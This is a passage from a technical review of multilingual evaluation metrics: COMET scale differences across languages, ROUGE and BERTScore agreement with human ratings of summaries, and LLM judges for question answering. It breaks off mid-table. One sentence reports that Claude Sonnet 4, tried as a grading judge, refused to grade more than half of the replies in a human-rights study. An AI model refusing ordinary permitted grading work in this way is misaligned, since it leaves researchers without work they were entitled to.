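Researchers usually compare multilingual systems by averaging their scores over all languages. Suppose system A makes two major errors per sentence in both German and Sinhala, while system B makes one in German and three in Sinhala. Both make the same number of errors in total. Using the average COMET scores from the experiment, A gets (81.2 + 89.3) / 2 = 85.2 and B gets (87.4 + 85.9) / 2 = 86.7. B scores higher because a German error lowers the score by about 5.8 points and a Sinhala error by only 3.2.

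The proposed remedy is to convert each score to a z-score, using a separate mean μ and standard deviation σ for each language:

z = (score − μ) / σ

The researchers estimate μ and σ from translations with zero to five planted errors, using the same number of translations for each error count. They don't publish μ or σ, so the means and standard deviations here are invented. If xCOMET has a mean of 78 and a standard deviation of 18 in German, the five-error average of 55.0 becomes (55.0 − 78) / 18 = −1.28. If the Japanese values are 61 and 24, the average of 31.9 becomes (31.9 − 61) / 24 = −1.21. The two averages were 23 points apart before this adjustment and are 0.07 standard deviations apart after it.

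Normalising the scores improves accuracy modestly. With all nine languages, COMET's correlation with the known quality rose from 0.89 to 0.93 for whole systems and from 0.42 to 0.48 for single translations. MetricX's rose from 0.83 to 0.88 and from 0.38 to 0.41. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because μ and σ come from the same collection of damaged sentences as the test. On real translations into German and Spanish, normalising the scores of a newer COMETKiwi raised its correlation with the human ranking of systems only from 0.45 to 0.47.

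The gains are small partly because rescaling can improve only comparisons between languages. Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, prove that no order-preserving rescaling can change the rank correlation with human ratings within a language, so if COMET ranks a poor Lao translation above a good one, it will still do so afterwards. Their method gives every combination of language and script the same distribution of scores, and it raised the correlation over all combinations together from 0.30 to 0.40.

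As they point out, this can also erase real differences. If a system is worse in Lao than in German and an evaluator calculates μ for each language from the system's own output, its average z-score will be zero in both. Estimating μ and σ from texts with planted errors avoids this, because those texts are designed to have the same quality in every language. But the values may not carry over to other kinds of text, and nobody has estimated them for answers to questions.

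### Where the unequal scales come from

A trained metric can learn a different scale for each language from the ratings in its training data. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, found that WMT raters gave translations from English an average of 84 out of 100 in German but 51 in Gujarati. The systems may well have been worse in Gujarati, but a metric trained on such ratings may also give low scores to good Gujarati translations.

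They tested this by retraining COMET without some of the rated Chinese translations. Leaving out the worst quarter raised the average score for an unchanged set of Chinese test translations from 77.0 to 78.9, and leaving out the best quarter lowered it to 75.1. These shifts are small compared with the gaps in the planted-error experiment, but the change to the ratings was milder than the real difference between German and Gujarati. Two years before the planted-error study, Zouhar and colleagues concluded that COMET scores are not comparable across languages.

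COMET scores also depend on the software version. In one competition, an old version of the COMET package gave a system's output 79.6 in German and 91.1 in Chinese. A newer version gave the same output 83.7 and 86.2, which cut the Chinese lead from 11.5 points to 2.5.

Script is another possible cause. Salvin and Hingmire took 1,400 expert-rated translations in each of five Indian languages and used a program to rewrite the translations and references in the Latin alphabet. COMET's average fell from 85.7 to 70.6 in Gujarati but rose from 71.9 to 72.9 in Marathi. Its rank correlation with the expert ratings fell in all five languages, with the largest drop in Tamil, from 0.63 to 0.24. Salvin and Hingmire attribute this to the tokeniser, which cuts the rewritten text into more pieces.

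The program that converts the text to Latin script makes mistakes, and nobody rated the converted text again. Salvin and Hingmire reply that such mistakes would have hurt BLEU and chrF just as much, but those scores hardly changed. This isn't quite convincing, because the same program converted both texts. A word it misspells the same way twice still matches for chrF, even if COMET's network no longer recognises it. The experiment does count against the idea that Latin script by itself raises scores, since scores fell for four of the five languages after conversion.

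### Is English at an advantage?

The planted-error experiment shows that the scales are unequal, but it can't show how scores for English output compare with those for other languages, because all its translations are from English into other languages. It also leaves out plain cosine similarity and BERTScore, so its results for trained metrics are weak evidence about either.

Zouhar and colleagues report a small comparison with English. To see how COMET scores worthless output, they replaced each translation with a fluent but unrelated sentence in the right language.

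| Translation | Real system | Unrelated sentence | Empty text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 83.7 | 37.3 | 33.5 |
| English to Chinese | 86.2 | 43.4 | 39.2 |
| German to English | 85.5 | 33.4 | 35.3 |
| Chinese to English | 80.3 | 35.0 | 37.4 |

An unrelated sentence is equally wrong in any language, but COMET scored the English ones lowest. It therefore doesn't favor English at the bottom of its scale, at least compared with German and Chinese. Useful answers are near the top, where the real systems' scores can't show whether COMET favors English because the systems may differ in quality.

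The training ratings aren't clearly higher for translations into English either. Zouhar and colleagues list average WMT ratings for translations into and out of English for 14 languages. Translations into English average higher for eight of them, including Gujarati and Finnish, and lower for six, including German and Chinese.

### Good translations into the wrong language

Trained metrics have another weakness that matters for question answering, where models sometimes reply in the wrong language. In *ACES*, a collection of 36,476 test cases, a metric has to choose between a good translation and a bad one. In 2,000 of the cases, the bad one is an accurate translation into a similar but wrong language, and the good one is machine output in the right language. Amrhein and colleagues score the metrics with

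τ = (right choices − wrong choices) / all choices

so a metric that guesses gets 0, and the share of right choices is (1 + τ) / 2.

| Metric | τ | Right choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.66 | 83% |
| BERTScore | 0.55 | 78% |
| COMET-22 | 0.08 | 54% |
| COMETKiwi | −0.31 | 35% |
| xCOMET-XL | −0.37 | 32% |
| MetricX-23 | −0.49 | 26% |
| MetricX-23 without a reference | −0.70 | 15% |

BLEU does best here because a sentence in the wrong language shares few words with the reference. Amrhein and colleagues suggest that the trained metrics fail because they use multilingual networks, which are trained in a way that encourages similar representations of a sentence and its translation. The resulting scores may depend very little on which language the translation is in. The failure is more understandable for metrics that don't use a reference, because their input doesn't specify the target language.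 The test is also a little unfair to metrics that measure meaning well, because the text in the wrong language may be the more accurate translation.

Some metrics that don't use a reference translation also scored an untranslated copy of the source sentence higher than a real translation. Metrics that use a reference usually scored the real translation higher.

Zouhar and colleagues measured how much COMET lowers a translation's score when it is in the wrong language. For translations from English into Russian, a system's Russian output scored 85.3. The same system's Ukrainian output scored 79.7 against the Russian references, and its Chinese output scored 53.6. An unrelated Russian sentence scored 46.3. COMET therefore deducts only about 6 points for Ukrainian instead of Russian, and it scores a correct Chinese translation higher than an unrelated Russian sentence. That ranking might suit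 an evaluator who cares only about facts, but it wouldn't suit someone who asked in Russian and can't read Chinese.

They recommend running a language-identification program first and scoring any output in an unexpected language as zero. The problem persists. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) included wrong-language and mixed-language text in a new set of tests for translation metrics, mostly between Japanese and Chinese.

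## Agreement with human ratings of summaries

Planted errors have a known severity but are artificial, so they can't show how well a metric scores what models actually write. Testing that requires people to read and rate model output, which several research groups have done for summaries in many languages. Summaries resemble free-form answers in that very different wordings can be equally good, though summaries are longer and have to select content from an article.

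*Beyond N-Grams*, a 2025 conference paper by Mondshine and colleagues, covers eight languages, two for each of four types of word structure. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro each summarized about 400 news articles per language. Raters read the article and scored each summary from 1 to 4 for coherence (whether it is grammatical and readable) and completeness (whether it captures the main ideas). Ratings in a trial run had varied little, which makes it hard to test how well a metric predicts them, so the researchers deliberately damaged a third of the summaries. They harmed coherence by reordering sentences or replacing words with their dictionary forms, and completeness by swapping names or inserting a sentence from another article.

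The table gives each metric's correlation with the coherence ratings of single summaries, calculated over both languages of a type together.

| Metric | Chinese, Yoruba | Japanese, Turkish | Spanish, Ukrainian | Arabic, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.25 |
| BLEU | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.30 |
| chrF | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.46 |
| ROUGE-1, multilingual tokeniser | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
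| BLEU, lemmatised text | – | – | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore, multilingual BERT | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| COMET | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

All the correlations are low, but only Arabic and Hebrew have negative ones. The pattern is similar but milder for completeness, with correlations of −0.20 for ROUGE-1, −0.10 for BLEU and −0.38 for chrF.

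### What a negative correlation does to a choice

A metric with a correlation of zero is useless for picking the better of two summaries, and one with a negative correlation tends to pick the worse. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a metric with correlation r puts two randomly chosen summaries in the right order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

This is 35% for chrF's −0.46 and 61% for COMET's 0.35, where guessing gives 50%.

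Comparisons of whole systems can be wrong far more consistently than comparisons of single summaries, because averaging over many summaries removes the noise but leaves the bias. In *HeSum*, Paz-Argaman, Mondshine and colleagues (2024) had seven experts rate Hebrew summaries from three systems on a scale of 1 to 5. One system, mLongT5, was a smaller model they had trained on 8,000 summaries from the same news sites as the test data.

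| System | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Coherence | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.6 | 77.3 | 4.48 | 4.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.7 | 77.0 | 4.38 | 3.98 |
| mLongT5 | 17.5 | 57.6 | 3.46 | 2.10 |

For single summaries, ROUGE had a correlation of about −0.16 with the ratings, which by the formula means it would put two summaries in the right order 45% of the time. A developer choosing by ROUGE would have picked mLongT5, which the experts rated far below the two GPT models. A developer using BERTScore with a Hebrew network would have picked GPT-4. mLongT5 had probably learned the sites' phrasing without learning to cover an article's content. It also copied a passage from the article in four of the 30 summaries that the researchers checked for errors. Neither GPT model did this.

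Choosing the system with the lowest ROUGE score wouldn't help, because irrelevant text scores low. It would also fail in Arabic, where ROUGE correlates positively with human ratings.

### Arabic and Hebrew separately

In an appendix, Mondshine and colleagues give the coherence figures for each language.

| Metric | Arabic | Hebrew | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.10 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
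| BLEU | 0.06 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| chrF | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.46 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| ROUGE-L, multilingual tokeniser | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore, multilingual BERT | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| COMET | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Only Hebrew has negative correlations, so the finding about strongly fusional languages is based on one language. Mondshine and colleagues attribute the finding to rich word structure, which makes whole-word matching miss good answers. But missed matches alone would move a correlation towards zero, not make it negative.

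For chrF and BLEU, the correlation for both languages combined is lower than the correlation for either language alone, which can happen when a metric's scores are on a different scale in each language. Hebrew summaries had an average coherence rating of 3.8 and Arabic ones 2.6. If chrF gives Hebrew lower scores than Arabic, its scores fall as ratings rise in the combined data, even if it ranks the summaries sensibly within each language. With the published ratings and equal numbers of summaries, chrF's correlations of 0.09 and −0.21 would combine to about −0.07 if its scores had the same average and spread in both languages. The combined figure of −0.46 therefore requires a large difference in scale. Combining the languages makes BERTScore look better, with a correlation of 0.15 compared with 0.05 in Arabic and −0.15 in Hebrew.

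The human ratings may be on different scales too. The paper reports a standard deviation of 1.1 for the Hebrew coherence ratings, but ratings that average 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 4 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.8. The Hebrew raters may have used the 1-to-5 scale from *HeSum*, which would raise the Hebrew average and make the combined correlations even harder to interpret.

### How far the repairs help

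Multilingual BERT's tokeniser raises ROUGE-1's agreement with human ratings from −0.25 to 0.10 for Arabic and Hebrew together. BLEU's agreement rises from −0.30 to 0.30 on lemmatised text, and from −0.10 to 0.40 on completeness. Nearly all of the benefit seems to be in Hebrew, where the tokeniser raises ROUGE-L's agreement from −0.26 to 0.46, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 in Arabic. Some of the Hebrew improvement could come from the software, because common ROUGE programs delete non-Latin letters, but chrF keeps them and its agreement is also negative in Hebrew.

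With the same tokeniser, ROUGE-1 matched human ratings of coherence slightly better for Spanish and Ukrainian, but worse for Chinese, Yoruba, Japanese and Turkish. Using it for every language would therefore improve agreement in some languages, with most of the gain in Hebrew, and reduce it in others.

The planted damage also affects the comparison. Some of it consisted of replacing words with their dictionary forms, which is what lemmatisation does, so after lemmatisation a summary damaged this way looks the same as the intact one. BLEU on lemmatised text can't detect this damage, and its higher correlation must come from other differences between the summaries. Mondshine and colleagues had no lemmatiser for Chinese, Japanese or Yoruba, so they deleted random words and changed conjunctions instead. Deleting words directly lowers ROUGE, which may be part of why ROUGE looks better in those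 languages. It can't be the whole reason, because Turkish, which did have a lemmatiser, has the highest ROUGE-1 figure of the eight languages (0.33).

COMET did best on coherence for both fusional types, even though it was trained to score translations. Mondshine and colleagues left its source field empty and gave it the summary and the reference. *SteerEval* (Casola, Shim and colleagues, 2026) used it the same way on a larger set of summaries, for which people had answered six yes-or-no questions about quality. COMET's average correlation ranged from 0.25 in German to 0.38 in Turkish, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Aya Expanse 8B, a small open model prompted as a judge. COMET had the advantage of a reference summary, which the judge was not given, so it could be tested only on summaries that had one.

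Casola and colleagues also tried moving COMET's embeddings away from English. They calculated the average difference between the embeddings of English sentences and those of their translations into the five languages, then subtracted a multiple of it from COMET's embeddings. Agreement with human ratings rose by 0.01 to 0.04 in all five languages. These small gains suggest that the part of an embedding that encodes the language interferes slightly with judging quality.

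### High- and low-resource languages, and an old judge

Each of Mondshine and colleagues' four types pairs a language they class as high-resource with one they class as low-resource.

| Metric | Coherence, high | Coherence, low | Completeness, high | Completeness, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, multilingual BERT | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore, one network per language | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
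| COMET | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| MoverScore | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Every metric agrees better with human ratings of coherence in the high-resource languages. For completeness, multilingual BERTScore's agreement is about equal in the two groups, and COMET's is clearly better in the low-resource group. Completeness is more relevant to question answering, so these results give little support to the idea that embedding metrics always rank answers less accurately in low-resource languages.

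The grouping of languages is also loose. Mondshine and colleagues classed languages as high- or low-resource by their share of the training text of GPT-3, a 2020 model, with a threshold of 0.1%. Arabic counts as high-resource at 0.03%, partly because raters were available, even though Turkish counts as low-resource at 0.06%. In *SteerEval*, German has the lowest COMET correlation, although it has plenty of training text.

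Gemini's scores agreed with human ratings less than BERTScore's or COMET's did in all four columns, and Mondshine and colleagues conclude that LLM judges lag behind other metrics. But MoverScore, an older embedding metric, did better than Gemini in only one column. More importantly, the judge was Gemini 1.0 Pro, a model from December 2023, and it had written half of the summaries it graded. The conclusion is also out of date. *Summarization Metrics for Spanish and Basque* (Barnes, Perez and colleagues, 2025) found that newer proprietary judges agreed with experts better than any older metric did, though open judges did poorly.

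The ratings limit how high any metric could score. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), averaged 0.40 for coherence and 0.47 for completeness. For Arabic, where no metric does well, agreement on coherence was only 0.32. Japanese has 188 annotations, compared with 2,212 for Ukrainian. The paper says that a single person rated the Japanese summaries, but it also reports an agreement figure for Japanese, which would need at least two raters.

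### Do the metrics work better in English?

*Beyond N-Grams* has no English summaries, so its low correlations can't show that the metrics do worse outside English. English results can be just as low. On SummEval, a set of 1,700 English summaries with expert ratings, Braun and colleagues report that ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of 0.17 with ratings of coherence and 0.28 with ratings of relevance. The corresponding correlations for BERTScore were 0.39 and 0.38.

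An older study, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages* (Koto, Lau and Baldwin, 2021), does include English. The researchers used 135 articles in each of eight languages, with summaries from two systems. They collected three ratings for each summary on focus (how much of the summary is in the reference) and coverage (how much of the reference is in the summary), for 4,320 rated items in total. BERTScore did best of the 19 metrics tested. The averages for the other seven languages in this table come from their published figures.

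| | English, focus | Other seven, focus | English, coverage | Other seven, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, multilingual BERT | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| BLEU | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| One rater with the other two | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

For every metric, the correlation with human ratings is lower in English than the average for the other languages. This may be because the English raters agreed with each other least (last row), and no metric can match noisy ratings closely. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, a standard correction, reduces the gap on focus from 0.12 to about 0.06 for BERTScore and from 0.08 to about 0.02 for ROUGE-1. The remaining gaps are too small to show that the metrics work worse in English, but the study gives no sign that they work better.

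The other languages also differ widely from one another. ROUGE-1's correlation with focus is 0.88 in German but 0.47 in Russian, so comparing English with all the other languages as a group hides most of the variation. The BERTScore figures are somewhat inflated because Koto and colleagues chose the layer of each network whose scores agreed best with these same ratings.

In *Re-Evaluating Evaluation for Multilingual Summarization*, Forde and colleagues (2024) had people choose between pairs of summaries. They found that standard metrics were unreliable in general, and more so in Chinese and Indonesian than in English. In Koto and colleagues' data, by contrast, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore agree with people better in Chinese and Indonesian than in English.

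All of these results concern ranking within a language, so they can't show whether English summaries get higher scores than equally good Chinese ones.

### Why the studies disagree

*Beyond N-Grams* and Koto and colleagues' study share three languages, so a different choice of languages can't explain the gap between the two studies.

| Language | ROUGE-1, coverage (Koto) | ROUGE-1, completeness (Mondshine) | BERTScore, coverage (Koto) | BERTScore, completeness (Mondshine) |
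|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Turkish | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Much of the difference probably comes from what the raters were shown. Koto and colleagues gave them the summary and the reference and asked how much of the information in one was also in the other, which is close to what an overlap metric is meant to measure. Mondshine and colleagues' raters read the article, so they could give full marks to a summary even if it contained different facts than the reference did or used quite different words. Koto and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that good summaries of the same article don't vary much in content, and that ratings based on whole articles tend to be poor.

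The age of the systems also affects agreement with human ratings. Koto and colleagues' summaries came from models that predate today's language models. *References Matter* (2025), a study of English summaries, compares the two generations directly and reports weak correlations for both, but lower ones for summaries by large language models. When most summaries are good, the remaining differences are subtle, and similarity to one reference is a poor measure of them. Adding references improved agreement for the older systems but not for the newer ones.

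How well a metric agrees with human ratings also depends on which quality people rate. Comparing a summary with a reference can show whether it covers the right points, but coherence depends on how the sentences fit together, which a count of shared words mostly ignores. Factual accuracy is even harder to measure. In *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024) had native speakers check generated biographies in English and Chinese against Wikipedia, and ROUGE scores did not track the errors the speakers found.

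Evaluations of current chatbots resemble the conditions in *Beyond N-Grams* more than those of the 2021 study, so the older study's agreement of 0.8 is a poor reason to trust ROUGE or BERTScore today. But a short factual answer leaves less choice of what to include than a summary does, so the low figures may understate how well these scores agree with human ratings in question answering.

### Reusing English ratings in other languages

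Because human ratings are expensive, Braun and colleagues tested whether English ratings could be reused for other languages. They machine-translated the SummEval articles, references and summaries into seven languages, scored the translated summaries, and compared the results with the original English ratings.

ROUGE-1 ranked the summaries similarly after translation into German, French, Spanish, Italian and Afrikaans, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between the English and the translated scores. The correlation was only 0.20 for Russian and 0.13 for Hindi. These low figures probably reflect a software fault rather than the languages' distance from English. Braun and colleagues used Google's ROUGE code, which deletes non-Latin letters by default. BLEU, which also counts words, still had correlations of 0.76 for Russian and 0.63 for Hindi.

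They also used an equivalence test to check whether each metric's agreement with the English ratings stayed the same. This test assumes that two correlations differ by more than a chosen margin, and checks for evidence against this assumption. An ordinary significance test can't establish that agreement stayed the same, because it may miss a real difference when there is too little data. With a margin of 0.05, 35% of the comparisons passed the equivalence test after a correction for the number of tests. With a stricter margin, based on how much the correlation varied from one expert to another, only 9% passed.

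Agreement didn't necessarily change in the remaining 91%. For factual consistency, the typical strict margin was just 0.013, so the data had to rule out even a tiny change. The order of the metrics was more stable. Where one metric clearly beat another in English, translation sometimes made the lead less certain but never reversed it. Translated ratings can therefore help in choosing a metric for a language close to English, but they don't establish how well that metric agrees with speakers of the language.

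### Adapting an embedding to a new language

Better text processing is not enough for languages that an encoder has never seen, such as Guaraní for LaBSE. In *Machine Translation Metrics for Indigenous Languages Using Fine-tuned Semantic Embeddings*, Krasner, Vasselli and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LaBSE on Spanish sentences and their translations into 13 Indigenous languages of the Americas. They adjusted only the embeddings of the Indigenous-language sentences, moving them towards LaBSE's existing Spanish embeddings. They then used the fine-tuned model in YiSi-1, a metric that matches tokens much as BERTScore does.

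The test used translations from Spanish, not summaries. The table compares the adapted metric with chrF++ on rank and linear correlation with human ratings. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, while linear correlation also depends on the distances between them.

| Language | Adapted YiSi-1, rank | chrF++, rank | Adapted YiSi-1, linear | chrF++, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
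| Guaraní | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Bribri | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Nahuatl | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The adapted metric has the higher linear correlation in all three languages, but chrF++ orders the Guaraní and Nahuatl translations slightly better. The adaptation therefore helps in choosing the better of two translations in Bribri, but hardly at all in the other two languages. Krasner and colleagues also trained a version of COMET on the adapted embeddings. Its average rank correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.60 for chrF++.

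The researchers don't report results for LaBSE without the extra training, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from that training and how much from YiSi-1. The method also needs translated text to train on, and they used human ratings to choose which network layers to use, but many low-resource languages have very little of either.

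## Human-checked question answering and the case for adding a judge

A question such as "In which city is the Tatra factory located?" has one correct answer, so similarity to a reference should be a better guide to quality in question answering than in summarization. People's ratings of answers in Czech, Slovak, Ukrainian and English suggest that it is, at least for ranking models. The ratings also show that an LLM judge agrees with people more closely than the older metrics do, although it makes more mistakes in English than in the other languages.

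### How a judge grades an answer

A program puts the question, the reference answer and the reply into a template with grading instructions, sends it to the judge, and reads the verdict from the output. For *CUS-QA*, Libovický and colleagues told LLaMA 3.3 70B that it was judging a trivia game, showed it the three texts, and allowed it to answer only "Yes" or "No". The tested model's score is the share of its replies that received a "Yes". The instructions were in English for every language.

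For the Tatra question, the judge might compare the reply "Kopřivnice" with the reference "V Kopřivnici". It only has to recognize two forms of the same name. Without the reference, it would have to rely on its own knowledge of where the factory is, which is unreliable here because LLaMA 3.3 itself got many of these questions wrong.

When answers need more grades than right or wrong, the judge needs a rubric that describes what earns each grade. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, used a five-point rubric, from strong rejection to strong endorsement, to classify models' replies about government restrictions. Two people who applied it to 100 replies gave the same grade to only 56. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, matched one of them on 80 replies and the other on 62. The researchers had first tried Claude Sonnet 4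 as the judge, but it refused to grade more than half of the replies.

Finer grades carry more information, but people often disagree about them. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.43 for the five-point rubric and between 0.78 and 0.91 for the right-or-wrong ratings of text answers in *CUS-QA*.

### The stated reasons for adding one

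Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) that a judge can recognize the same meaning in different words and handle loosely formatted replies. It can also read each answer in its original language while the instructions stay in English. Their judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, grades answers from 1 to 5.

They also added the judge because embedding metrics might favour English, a concern they state but don't test. English still scored highest when the judge graded Gemini 1.5 Flash on a reading test, with an average of 4.94 compared with 4.61 to 4.78 in six other languages. It is unclear from the grades alone whether the English answers were better or the judge graded them more generously. On a different task, extracting key phrases from European court judgments, the judge gave Maltese 3.79 and English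 3.77.

Ioannou and colleagues' summaries of European laws show why a second opinion can be useful. Of the six languages, Greek scored lowest on ROUGE but highest on cosine similarity, which they take as a sign that the Greek summaries kept the meaning while using different words. However, Greek and Bulgarian, the only two languages with non-Latin scripts, both scored 0.05 on ROUGE, while the other four scored between 0.11 and 0.20. ROUGE software that deletes non-Latin letters would produce the same pattern. With only 25 summaries per language, someone who reads Greek could have checked the Greek ones in an afternoon.

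### Ranking whole models

In *CUS-QA*, the two raters saw the reference answer and decided whether the reply was correct. They could accept a reply with minor invented details if these didn't change its overall meaning. They also rated whether the reply was entirely true, relevant (containing only what the question asked for), and coherent (grammatical and in the right language).

Libovický and colleagues compared the resulting order of five models with the order from each metric, using Spearman's rank correlation:

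ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. If a metric swaps two neighbouring models out of five, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. The table gives the published averages over six cases (questions about three countries, each in the local language and in English), followed by the averages without Ukraine.

| Metric | All six cases | Without Ukraine |
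|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| BLEURT | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA 3.3 as judge | 0.95 | 1.00 |

According to the paper's text, the correlations for BLEU, chrF and ROUGE-L all exceed 0.85. This is true of their linear correlations (0.88, 0.93 and 0.92), but only chrF's rank correlation is above 0.85. BLEU suits these answers badly because most are shorter than four words. Its scores on the text questions range from 0.7 to 7.4 out of 100.

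The second column is needed because the detailed results contain an error. The automatic scores listed for questions about Ukraine are copies of the scores for Czechia, and the published correlations seem to use them. With the copied scores, the judge's correlation for questions about Ukraine in English is 0.70, which matches the published figure. Another table in the paper appears to give the correct judge scores. With those, the judge ranks the five models in the same order as people did in all six cases.

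That result is less impressive than it looks, because with only five models a random order would reach 0.90 or better about 4% of the time.

### Why names help the older metrics

Libovický and colleagues think the lexical metrics do well because so many answers contain names. A correct answer to the question about the gin distillery has to include "Žufánek", and a wrong one is unlikely to share many letters with that name. Only 4% of the Czech answers to text questions are full sentences, compared with 14% of the Ukrainian ones. Between 85% and 94% of the text items mention a place, but this count includes names in the question, so it overstates how many answers are names.

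Some answers are harder to match. One question asks which international award a Ukrainian artist received, and the English reference is "For the best musical composition". "Best original score" could be an acceptable answer, but it shares only one word with the reference.

The dataset also contains questions about photographs, such as ones that ask for the name of a singer or a cave. These answers are also short and often contain names, but chrF's system-level correlation drops to 0.55, while the judge's is 1.00. Names alone are not enough to make a lexical metric reliable. The models got most of these questions wrong, so chrF largely measured how closely wrong answers resembled the reference.

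### Extra words and replies in another language

Some of the advantages claimed for judges can be checked against the human ratings. People accepted 20.9% of the answers that Mistral 7B, a small French model, gave to questions about Slovakia in English, but only 12.8% of its answers in Slovak. The judge also accepted more of the English answers (22.7% versus 14.2%), but their chrF score was slightly lower (14.9 versus 15.5). Many of Mistral's correct English answers contained more than the question asked for or were too general, which was rarely a problem in Slovak. Extra words lower the precision part of chrF even when the answer is right.

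Changing the prompt had a similar effect. Libovický and colleagues asked the models the same questions with differently worded instructions, which changed the style of the answers but rarely the facts. The chrF scores varied most for LLaMA 3.3 on questions about Czechia in English. Their standard deviation across prompts was 5.3 points, nearly a third of the gap between the best and worst of the five models. The standard deviation of its judge scores was 1.6 points, a twentieth of the corresponding gap.

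The photograph questions test replies in another language. The table compares LLaMA 3.2 Vision with Maya, a weaker model, on questions in the three local languages. The "fully acceptable" column counts answers that were also true, relevant and coherent.

| Language and model | Correct | Fully acceptable | Judge | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, LLaMA 3.2 | 9.7% | 1.8% | 9.7% | 9.1 |
| Czech, Maya | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 11.6 |
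| Slovak, LLaMA 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.8% | 10.2% | 13.4 |
| Slovak, Maya | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 15.6 |
| Ukrainian, LLaMA 3.2 | 16.2% | 8.3% | 15.2% | 6.5 |
| Ukrainian, Maya | 3.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 12.3 |

chrF prefers Maya in all three languages, although LLaMA 3.2 gave far more correct answers. Nearly all of LLaMA 3.2's drop from "correct" to "fully acceptable" comes from the coherence criterion, which an answer fails if it is ungrammatical or in the wrong language. The wrong language is the likelier reason, because the model's answers to the English questions seldom failed. The judge still recognized most of the correct answers.

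However, the judge decided only whether answers were correct, and it agrees less with people when they also require answers to be relevant and coherent. An evaluator who cares which language the reply is in has to check that separately.

### Agreement on single answers

The next table shows how closely scores for single answers to the text questions correlate with human ratings of correctness. M-Prometheus is a language model trained specifically to grade in many languages.

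| Questions | chrF | ROUGE-L | BLEURT | LLaMA 3.3 judge | M-Prometheus judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia, in Czech | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Slovakia, in Slovak | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Ukraine, in Ukrainian | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Czechia, in English | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Slovakia, in English | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
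| Ukraine, in English | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The copying error doesn't seem to affect these figures, because verdicts on Czech questions could hardly correlate at 0.88 with ratings of answers to Ukrainian questions. ROUGE-L's average is low mainly because of Ukrainian, where the software probably deleted the Cyrillic letters. Without Ukrainian, the average would be 0.54.

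The comparison is a little unfair to chrF because the human ratings and the judge's verdicts are all either 0 or 1, while chrF gives graded scores. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.1 and 0.3 and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.9. chrF has separated them perfectly, but its correlation with the ratings is only 0.85. This may explain part of the gap between 0.59 and 0.79, although chrF also makes real mistakes, such as giving long correct answers low scores.

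The judge can rank the models perfectly and still misjudge single answers because it tends to make mistakes on the same questions for every model. A mistake that affects all models alike changes their scores but not their order. Libovický and colleagues mention Czech questions involving the singer Karel Gott and the football club Baník Ostrava as examples. They found no pattern that would predict which questions the judge gets wrong.

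### More mistakes in English

The most surprising result in the table is that agreement with people is worse in English for every scorer, except for ROUGE-L's Ukrainian figure. The next table compares the judge's verdicts with people's, as percentages of all text answers, averaged over the five models. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Questions | Both accept | Only people accept | Only the judge accepts | Both reject |
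|---|---|---|---|---|
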